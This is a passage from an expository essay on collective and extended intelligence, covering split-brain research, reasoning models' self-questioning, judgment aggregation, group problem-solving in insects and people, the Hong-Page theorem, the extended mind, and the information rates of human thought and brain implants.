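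Brain scans of BT support the main finding. *New findings in split-brain science*, a University of California news article (Fernandez, 2025), reports that the two halves of his brain were as well synchronised as a healthy person's. The researchers suspect that signals from the front of his brain now take a new route through the remaining fibres at the back. If so, unity does not decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut, and a fairly narrow link may be enough to preserve it once the brain has had time to adapt.

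But two halves that work well together might still be two conscious minds. De Haan and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem of shared control over the body. The patient would choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner reads the answer from each half of the brain separately. Two minds that choose independently should agree only about a quarter of the time. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, since two minds with the same habits and some remaining connections might also tend to agree. The review concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to tell whether there is one mind or two. It also allows for answers in between, such as two minds that share some experiences.

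### One thread or several

Even an undivided brain makes few decisions at once. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), writes that a human brain takes in signals from a few million sensors and has perhaps a billion neurons firing at any moment. All this activity leads to something like a majority vote, a few times a second, on what to do next. He suspects this is because an animal cannot walk in two directions at once. He thinks our single thread of conscious experience has the same origin, and that language follows it by putting one word after another.

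As an alternative, Wolfram imagines a multiway mind, in which lines of thought can branch, continue side by side and merge again. Someone deciding whether to move abroad has to imagine going and then staying, while keeping the first result in a working memory of perhaps five to seven items. A multiway mind could follow both possibilities at once, and something it discovered in one, say about schools, could change the other halfway through. He suggests that a language model could work similarly if it produced a network of connected texts instead of a single sequence.

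Wolfram argues that adding neurons would not give a brain several threads, because the extra neurons would still feed into the same stream of decisions. A larger brain of the present design could use many more concepts than the 30,000 or so common words of a human language, and it could follow more deeply nested sentences. But it would still make one decision at a time, like a company that hires more analysts for the same director. To get several threads, the system has to collect its results differently. Evolution mostly produced several threads by producing more animals, and in humans language connects the threads. Wolfram adds that octopuses could conceivably have several threads in one body.

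This argument about design has no experiment behind it, but it seems right about decisions. It applies less to the rest of thinking, since Wolfram himself describes a great deal of unconscious activity happening in parallel. A multiway mind would also need to merge threads that had reached incompatible conclusions, which could take up much of the time it saved.

### A society inside one mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Even a single stream of thought, in his view, comes from many of these processes rather than from a single thinker. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one process relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Those rely on still simpler ones, and the simplest do nothing that anyone would call thinking.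 Minsky called these processes agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents.

On this view, a person can want both to keep building the tower and to knock it down, because different processes are competing for control. The normal brain therefore rates only "mostly" for having one set of goals. It still does not count as many minds, because none of Minsky's agents could count as a mind. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) extends the idea to higher levels, arguing that a sufficiently varied population at one level can become the material for a new individual at the next, from neurons to people to organisations. It notes that neurons and people resolve conflicts in quite different ways.

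Reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before answering, may contain something closer to a society of minds. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other areas to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. Another language model then searched the working for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer, or a change or clash of viewpoints. After controlling for the length of the working, DeepSeek-R1's was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B the gaps were 46 and 38 points. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's working included objections to its own assumptions,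 while the ordinary model went straight on to a wrong answer.

To test whether this behaviour improves the answers, Kim and colleagues examined a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose a feature, which is a pattern of internal activity associated with a recognisable kind of content, that is active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8 percent.

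A randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something specific to the surprise feature. One likely reason is that strengthening this feature made the model check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle.

In a further experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Self-questioning and clashes of viewpoint became more common, although nothing rewarded them directly. Models trained first on written dialogues improved faster than those trained first on monologues with the same correct answers. After 40 steps, the dialogue group had reached 38 percent accuracy and the monologue group 28 percent.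 In a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 percent and 18 percent.

These results are good evidence that a model reasons better when it questions its own work. They are weaker evidence that the model contains a society. The voices share everything written so far, take turns in a single stream of text, and produce one answer. By the four criteria they belong to one mind, and in Wolfram's terms they are a single thread whose tone keeps changing. Kim and colleagues do not take sides on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. A discussion among separate models is different. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a round-table method, also inspired by Minsky, in which running the participants on different underlying models proved critical.

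### Judgments that no member holds

A group can also reach a judgment that differs from those of its members. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant should have a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
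| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent. But most judges find no inadmissible evidence, most find no forced confession, and most still favour a retrial, which requires one or the other. The defendant therefore gets a retrial if the judges vote on the outcome, but not if they vote on each ground and apply the law to the results.

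A cleverer voting rule would not help. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent opinions.
- It counts all members equally.
- It treats every proposition in the same way.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

The case of the three judges shows why. If the rule treats all members and all propositions alike, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Each ground has one judge who accepts it and two who accept its denial. The group must accept exactly one of these, so one supporter and two supporters must lead to opposite verdicts. The court then contradicts itself either way. If two supporters are enough and one is not, it rejects both grounds but orders a retrial. If one is enough and two are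 not, it accepts both grounds but refuses a retrial.

To stay consistent, a group must therefore give up one of these conditions, for example by voting only on the grounds. The result can be further from the members' views than in Pettit's example. If the law recognised a third ground and each judge accepted a different ground, all three judges would favour a retrial. But each ground would fail by two votes to one, so a court that votes on grounds would refuse the retrial.

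Sceptics reply that "the court's judgment" is only shorthand for what three people did. In one sense this is correct, because anyone who knows all the votes and the procedure can work out the result. But the judges' opinions alone do not determine it. The same three people with the same opinions can grant or refuse a retrial, depending on the voting procedure, and someone who asked each judge about the outcome and counted the answers would predict it wrongly. So a description of the members has to include how they are organised. A complete description of a brain would likewise mention only neurons and their connections, and few people conclude that the brain's intelligence is just a way of describing neurons.

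Another objection is empirical, that real groups may rarely behave this way. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looked at cases in which a court had stated premises that only a minority of its judges supported. If those premises influenced later decisions as much as reasons with majority support did, the court would seem to have a mind of its own. The paper found no such gap between the court's attitudes and those of its members. This is a first test of one kind of institution, and it does not affect List and Pettit's proof, but it suggests that the paradox alone is a poor reason to believe that groups commonly have minds of their own.

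A group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments without being better. In the case with three grounds, all three judges might be right that the defendant deserves a retrial, in which case the court's procedure produced the wrong decision.

### Whether intelligence is always plural

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of superintelligence as one enormous mind is "almost certainly wrong", because intelligence has always come from interaction between different perspectives. They argue mainly from history. Primate intelligence, they say, grew with the size of social groups. Language then allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts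 without understanding what they did for the economy, and write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

Evans and colleagues see language models as the next step because they learn from the accumulated record of human communication. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and later trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. This resembles Wolfram's branching and merging threads. While the copies work separately, they count as many minds on most of the criteria, but once they combine their results they might count as one, so such a system would have no fixed number of minds. Evans and colleagues conclude that designing institutions for agents deserves as much effort as designing the agents. A courtroom, for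 instance, depends more on well-defined roles such as judge and jury than on who fills them.

The history is less persuasive as a guide to machines. Human intelligence may have grown through groups partly because larger brains needed so much energy, growth time and wiring. Machines do not have the same constraints, so they need not follow the same path. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as only one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling up existing systems, new methods, and AI that improves AI. They add that several of these could happen at once, which fits the evidence better than a prediction that only one can succeed.

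Evans and colleagues also rely on the experiments with reasoning models, which two of them helped to carry out. They write that conversation within the models' reasoning "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. But the experiments that tested cause and effect directly used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. Voices that take turns in one text also differ greatly from billions of separate agents with their own memories, so we can learn little about the agents from the voices. And if a model that argues with itself counts as a society, so would a single enormous model that did the same, and the claim that intelligence is plural would no longer rule out the giant mind that Evans and colleagues reject.

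## What groups of people and insect colonies do better than individuals

A group may solve problems that its members cannot solve alone, whether or not it counts as one mind. It can do better than its average member and still do worse than its best one. In that case, its main advantage is that people don't have to find out who the best member is.

### Bees, ants and people

When a honeybee colony splits, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, which hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. In *Nest-site selection in honey bees* (2001), Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman measured how well swarms choose. They offered each of five swarms the same choice of five nest boxes. One box held about 40 litres, a good size for a colony, and the other four held a cramped but acceptable 15. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. Swarms choosing at random would do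 that well only about once in 150 tries.

A scout that finds a site returns and dances on the surface of the cluster to show other scouts the direction and distance. Scouts dance longer for better sites, so those sites gain visitors faster. Once about 20 to 30 scouts are at one site together, they return and rouse the swarm to fly there. Most scouts inspect only one site, so the swarm as a whole compares the sites, not any single bee. Each scout still judges her own site alone, and the swarm adds search and comparison without making any scout's judgment more accurate.

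Carrying a large load allows a more direct test, because both ants and people do it alone and in groups. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) built a puzzle in which a T-shaped load has to pass through two narrow doorways. The solution takes several indirect turns, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T through the first door, is wrong. They made the puzzle in different sizes with the same proportions, for single ants, groups of ants, single people and groups of people.

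Some of the human groups could talk. The others wore masks and glasses, could not speak or gesture, and sensed one another only through the handles they pulled, much as ants do. Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the paper at length, gives these results:

| Who moved the load | How often they succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Single ants | Very rarely |
| About 7 ants | About half the time |
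| About 80 ants | Always, given enough tries |
| Single people | About 60% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people, no talking | About 17% in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people, talking | About 75% in under 13 attempts |

Larger groups of ants did better because they keep the load moving steadily, and this motion works as a short-term memory that no single ant has. In the researchers' model, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds and then pulls whichever way the load is going. With 80 ants on the load, no newcomer can change its course, so the load slides along a wall until it reaches an opening.

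In the silent human groups, too, people followed the load once it moved. Force meters in the handles showed that the first few people to pull settled the direction, in effect by majority, and everyone else then joined in. The groups tended to try the most obvious move first, which in this puzzle is usually wrong. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who cannot debate will back the option they expect others to choose, even if they privately prefer another. Unlike a single ant, which has no plan of its own, a person who follows the load may be giving up a better plan.

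Groups of people who could talk avoided this loss, but they performed only about as well as their average member and did not surpass their best one, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the researchers' own summary. They were also much slower, because they spent so long discussing each move. The puzzle may be an unfavorable test of human groups, since one person can see and think through the whole of it. Giancotti adds that the groups did not have paper, training or a day to think it over, all of which people normally use when they work together.

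### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in their scores. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) looked for a similar factor in groups by testing 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and planning a shopping trip, then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

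Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, the correlation between tasks averaged 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation, and the next factor for 18 percent. A group's *c* score correlated with its result at checkers at 0.52, while the average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance.

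Across both studies, *c* correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15), the highest scorer's intelligence (0.19), and the members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41), though only some groups wore the badges that recorded this. Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the emotion-reading test.

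Other researchers have had much less success in finding the factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) covers 19 samples with 1,359 groups in all. Seven samples came from researchers unconnected with Woolley, and all their attempts to reproduce *c* failed partly or completely, while every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators succeeded. On average, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 in the five samples that measured it, but earlier reviews of group performance had put it at 0.28, which would make the two about equally good predictors. Rowe and colleagues also estimate that around 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

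The strongest support for the factor comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a single general factor. How members worked together predicted it best, followed by individual skill and then the group's make-up. However, *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same research team, and that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which disagree with it. The analysis therefore adds a lot of data but doesn't answer the main complaint, that other researchers mostly don't find the factor.

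The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) tested 105 pairs of students on reasoning problems with one correct answer. The members' average intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's general score, far above Woolley's 0.15. Skill at reading emotions still helped, but taking equal turns in conversation made no difference. Some of Woolley's tasks, such as typing a text together or agreeing on a shopping trip, depend less on reasoning and more on coordination, so her *c* may partly measure teamwork.

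Even if *c* is real, it only measures how groups compare with each other. Every group could still do worse than its members would have done alone. Blanchard and colleagues compared pairs with individuals on a test of abstract patterns. People working alone averaged 69 percent, and pairs averaged 80, clearly better than the average member. But if scores roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly paired people should score around 78 to 81 alone, so the pairs did about as well as their better member.

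The largest gain came on a task that relied on memory. Participants had three minutes to learn which symptoms went with which form of an invented virus, and then diagnosed patients. People scored 55 percent alone and 86 percent in pairs, well above the 66 to 71 percent expected of the better member. Pairs may have done better because they could pool what each person remembered, though practice may also have contributed.

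### Diversity against ability

The best-known mathematical argument that groups can beat their ablest members comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. It does not rely on errors cancelling out, as theorems about majority votes do. Their agents work in relay: one improves a solution until it gets stuck, another continues from there, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution any further. The theorem assumes a very large pool of agents of a limited number of types, and four further conditions:

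- Wherever an agent starts, it ends at a solution at least as good, which it cannot improve any further by itself.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some type of agent in the pool can improve it.
- One type of agent has the highest average score, with no ties.

According to the theorem, under these conditions a large enough group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individual performers.

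To see why, suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 points, and there are two types of agent, P and Q.

| Starting solution | P ends at | Q ends at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (1 point) | D | A |
| B (2 points) | D | B |
| C (3 points) | C | D |
| D (10 points) | D | D |
| Average points | 8.25 | 5.75 |

P is the better agent, so in a huge pool that is half P and half Q, the ten best performers are all P. They all get stuck at C, so the team scores 8.25 on average, no better than one of them alone. Ten agents drawn at random include both types in all but about one draw in 512, and a team with both types always reaches D. Page's explanation, in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), is that the best problem solvers may think alike and so add little to one another.

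In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the theorem a misuse of mathematics. Her main objection is that the assumptions already contain most of the result. The third condition guarantees that a team containing every type always finds the best solution. The fourth, together with the huge pool, makes the top performers all copies of one agent, and the second guarantees that this agent sometimes fails. The theorem then shows only that everyone together does better than many copies of one person. A real employer's ten best candidates would be ten different people, and the theorem does not show that those ten would lose. In the toy case, the two best agents of different types are P and Q, who always reach D.

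Thompson also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations show the value of random selection, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the random groups' success, if one measures it by the number of different methods in the group. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) lists this reply and another by Kuehn, and criticizes supporters such as the political theorist Hélène Landemore for still relying on the theorem. It also proves a theorem in the same style with the opposite conclusion, that ability beats diversity.

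A defender could also say that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its assumptions, and that this one usefully identifies when extra talent of the same kind stops helping. That is reasonable, but the theorem's usefulness then depends on how often real problems meet its conditions, and the simulations provide little evidence about that. In the simulations, as described in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, the possible solutions lie on a circle, each with a random value, and an agent looks for better ones at certain distances ahead. Because the values are random, the problem has no pattern to understand, so the usual kind of expertise cannot exist. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) repeated and analysed the simulations in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They conclude that diversity may sometimes beat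 ability, but that these models do not provide reliable evidence of when it does.

The relay also needs everyone to recognise a better solution when they see one. *The more the merrier?* tested this with two types of hard problem that fewer than one in five people could solve. It showed the correct solutions to people who had failed, and 88 percent accepted them for one type of problem but only 36 percent for the other. A group working on the second type may therefore reject the right answer even when one of its members has found it. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, found that even when a group can recognise the best answer, it is sometimes better for members to work separately and for the group to take the best result than to work in relay, depending on the members' skill and the complexity of the problem.

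### What coordination costs

Adding members to a group also adds connections between them. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. If every pair needed ten minutes a week to keep each other informed, each person would spend 1.5 hours a week in a group of 10, 16.5 hours in a group of 100, and 166.5 of the week's 168 hours in a group of 1,000.

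One of the main reasons organisations form hierarchies is to limit the number of lines of communication. One director with nine managers, each in charge of ten people, makes an organisation of 100 with only 99 reporting lines, a fiftieth of the possible pairs. Large brains limit their wiring in a similar way. Both arrangements have drawbacks. In the organisation, a message between two people in different teams has to pass through both managers and the director, each of whom may shorten it, misunderstand it or forget it. The director hears directly from only the nine managers, so the organisation's members can together know something that nobody with the power to act on it knows.

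Coordination can reduce efficiency even in very small groups. Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt (2018), in *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, note that ants carrying a load together are often slower and less efficient than a lone ant with a load it can manage. They suspected that this was because ants surrounding a load have to walk and pull in awkward positions, but experiments with one to four desert ants did not support that explanation, and the cause remains unclear. Carrying a load together is still worthwhile for the colony when the load is too big for one ant.

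### More work, more kinds of knowledge, more depth

The clearest advantage of groups is that they can search more places, remember more facts and do more work at once. Honeybee scouts, for example, can inspect many sites at the same time. Members of a group can also specialise. Each of the 400 engineers behind Bostrom's computer chip could spend years on one part of the design.

Depth of understanding is harder to add. If a proof requires someone to see how twenty ideas fit together, and nobody can keep more than seven in mind, then twenty people with one idea each are not much help. Someone has to restate the ideas so that they fit into one head, or split the proof into parts that people can check separately. *Copy or collaborate?* describes how Einstein, stuck on a contradiction in physics in 1905, talked it over for a night with his friend Michele Besso, who reminded him of an idea of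 Ernst Mach's. The conversation was essential, but Einstein still put the ideas together in his own mind, and he had the solution the next morning.

Groups can sometimes do better than this. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a known theorem, and within about six weeks they had one that no participant had worked out alone. Mathematics suits this kind of collaboration because other people can check each step. Over longer periods, groups also add depth by turning hard discoveries into concepts that later students learn quickly. A first-year student today can use calculus to solve problems that the best mathematicians before Newton could not, without needing a larger cortex. But each new concept must still be simple enough for someone to learn.

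### Whether institutions are already superintelligent

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". They all do, but this is a low standard, since two people carrying a sofa that neither could carry alone would also meet it.

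Under the stricter definitions, the claim mostly fails. Companies don't meet Bostrom's definition because they excel in only a few fields. The team of experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard is itself a very good institution, so existing institutions could at best come close to matching it.

Weyl widens the term for a different purpose. He argues that engineers who picture superintelligence as a separate machine build systems that get too little feedback from people, which makes the systems dangerous and less useful. He considers a system's ability to monitor itself and respond to new information more important than its ability to complete a task as a human would. His example is Kaizen, the Japanese method of continuous improvement in factories, which gave workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process so that they could improve their own step. Nobody can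 teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers have to decide what is most worth knowing. This explains well how institutions limit the effort that coordination takes, whether or not one calls them superintelligent.

Weyl also stresses common knowledge, where people know something, know that the others know it, and so on. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody acts on it until a child laughs. The silent groups with the T-shaped load may have had the same problem, if several people privately doubted the obvious move and couldn't tell that the others did too.

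## Connecting a brain to machines and to other brains

People share ideas mostly through speech and writing, which carry only a small part of what each person knows. A more direct way to extend the cortex would be to connect it to a computer or to another brain. A brain-computer interface reads brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine, or sends signals into the brain by stimulating it. Some philosophers think people extend their minds without such an interface whenever they rely on a notebook or a phone.

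### The notebook argument

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the body. The philosopher Gertler explains that one part of their argument is about processing and the other about beliefs. The processing part uses the video game Tetris, in which a player can check whether a falling block will fit by imagining it turned or by pressing a button that turns it on the screen. A quarter turn takes about a second in the head but 0.3 seconds with the button, so players press the button partly to think. Clark and Chalmers say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

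The part about beliefs, which Gertler considers more contentious, compares two people who want to visit a museum in New York:

1. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed this even before she called it to mind.
2. Her memory counts as a belief because of what it does. It stores the address until she needs it, and together with her wish to see the museum it explains where she goes.
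3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes important facts in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. The entry does for him what memory does for Inga.
4. Being inside or outside the skull makes no difference by itself.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and the notebook is part of his mind.

Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Not every book or website meets these conditions, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that the last one was necessary.

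Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in a chapter of Menary's *The Extended Mind* (2010), reply that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. The heart depends on the lungs at every moment, for example, but the lungs are not part of the heart. They add that ink marks, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean. Human memory also has quirks that a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

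The point about coupling is correct, but the argument also depends on its second and third steps, according to which the notebook does the same job as a memory. People mainly disagree about how similar the two jobs have to be, and those who describe memory in more detail will find fewer notebooks that qualify. The answer matters less than it seems for how capable a thinking system can be, because Otto reaches the museum with his notebook whether or not it counts as part of his memory.

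Clark applied the idea to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. But a language model fits Otto's conditions poorly, because it produces text the user has never seen or accepted, and trusting it automatically would be unwise. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate term, "midtention", for such cases, because a system that suggests the next line of a drawing or a sentence helps to form what the person intends.

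Clark also worries that people will be left helpless if a power cut or cyberattack takes these services away, according to New Scientist. The magazine describes a 2019 experiment in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped an extra word into the file, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. A notebook resembles a memory because its owner trusts it, and that trust also lets other people tamper with it unnoticed.

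### Kurzweil's forecast

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a much closer connection. He describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, with simple shapes at the bottom and abstract ideas at the top. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he forecasts that in the 2030s, tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the upper levels of this hierarchy to artificial levels in the cloud. He argues that a growing neocortex gave our ancestors language and art, and that the artificial part could keep growing because it would not need to fit inside a skull.

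*Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 paper, works out that such robots would have to settle at the brain's neurons and synapses and transmit up to about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. The forecast depends on robots that can do this, and nobody has built one. Today's implants use electrodes. Neuralink's has about a thousand, compared with the 250 million axons of the corpus callosum.

Distance would not be a serious obstacle. A signal can travel through optical fibre to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back in about 10 milliseconds, less than the 15 milliseconds it takes to cross the brain through myelinated axons. Translating between the brain and the artificial levels would be harder. The artificial levels would have to learn to interpret the activity of one particular brain, and the brain would have to learn to use the signals they returned. Nobody has shown that an artificial region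 can give a healthy cortex an ability it lacked.

### Ten bits per second

The usual argument for implants is that people think much faster than they can type or speak. Zheng and Meister (2024) tested this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* by estimating how much information, in bits, people produce. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough for 1,024.

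An expert typist writes about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. A keyboard with 32 keys might seem to give 5 bits per character, but English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. With this taken into account, each character carries only about 1 bit:

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

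In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister said that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes the keys, since that doesn't change the text. It relies on the typist's knowledge of English, and typists slow down drastically when they copy random characters.

Finger speed does not seem to be what limits people's information rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or 17.7 bits per second.

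| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The range is wide, so "about 10" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figures for listening and speaking differ threefold, although one person's speech is what another listens to. The higher figure comes from Coupé and colleagues (2019), who, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, multiplied the information in each syllable (5 to 8 bits, depending on the language) by the number of syllables per second. Languages with less information per syllable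 are spoken faster, so all 17 languages come out near 39 bits per second. Zheng and Meister assumed 160 words a minute and 1 bit per character. Their method accounts much more for the listener's ability to predict what comes next, so less of the speech counts as new information.

The senses take in far more information than people act on. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister therefore estimate that people act on only about one bit in every 100 million they receive. They know of no good explanation for such a large ratio.

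### Objections to the figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle calculates that posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. Angle heads Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has a commercial interest in a high figure.

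Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They consider kittens raised seeing only roughly vertical stripes, with orientations covering 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This doesn't answer the objection about balance, which concerns what the brain does from moment to moment. That objection seems right, but it matters less for conveying ideas than for designing a robotic leg. Sauerbrei himself called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

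The figure is also a poor measure of intelligence. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 35 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. A grandmaster's move conveys no more bits than a beginner's, although it is much better. Being able to send more bits would therefore not improve a person's thinking.

### What implants can add

Companies and laboratories measure implants in several ways, and the results are hard to compare. In *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, a 2025 study, the user selects targets and the rate is

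$$B = \frac{\log_2 N \times \max(S - F,\ 0)}{T}$$

where $N$ is the number of targets, $S$ the successful trials, $F$ the failed ones and $T$ the total time. Someone who selects among eight targets and gets 50 right and 10 wrong in a minute scores 3 × 40 / 60 = 2 bits per second. This formula treats all targets as equally likely, whereas the typing estimate discounts predictable letters.

Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, which comes to about 5 bits per second by the same method. Devices that need no surgery are slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for a headband interface, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse.

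The highest figure is over 200 bits per second, in Paradromics' *Think Fast*. The company played sounds to sheep and used its implant to identify those sounds from activity in the auditory cortex. This is a good test of how much the device can read, but the sheep were not trying to communicate, and a person using it to communicate would still have to decide what to say.

A megabyte is 8 million bits. The table shows how long a person would need to convey that much information without a break.

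| Channel | Bits per second | Time for one megabyte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headband interface | 0.4 | 231 days |
| Handwriting implant | 1.5 | 62 days |
| Speech implant | 5.2 | 18 days |
| Expert typing | 10 | 9 days |
| Speech, by Coupé's measure | 39 | 2.4 days |
| Paradromics' rate in sheep | 200 | 11 hours |
| Home internet at 100 megabits per second | 100,000,000 | 0.08 seconds |

The typist could copy an ordinary one-megabyte text file faster, in 28 hours, because the file stores each character in 8 bits when English needs only about one.

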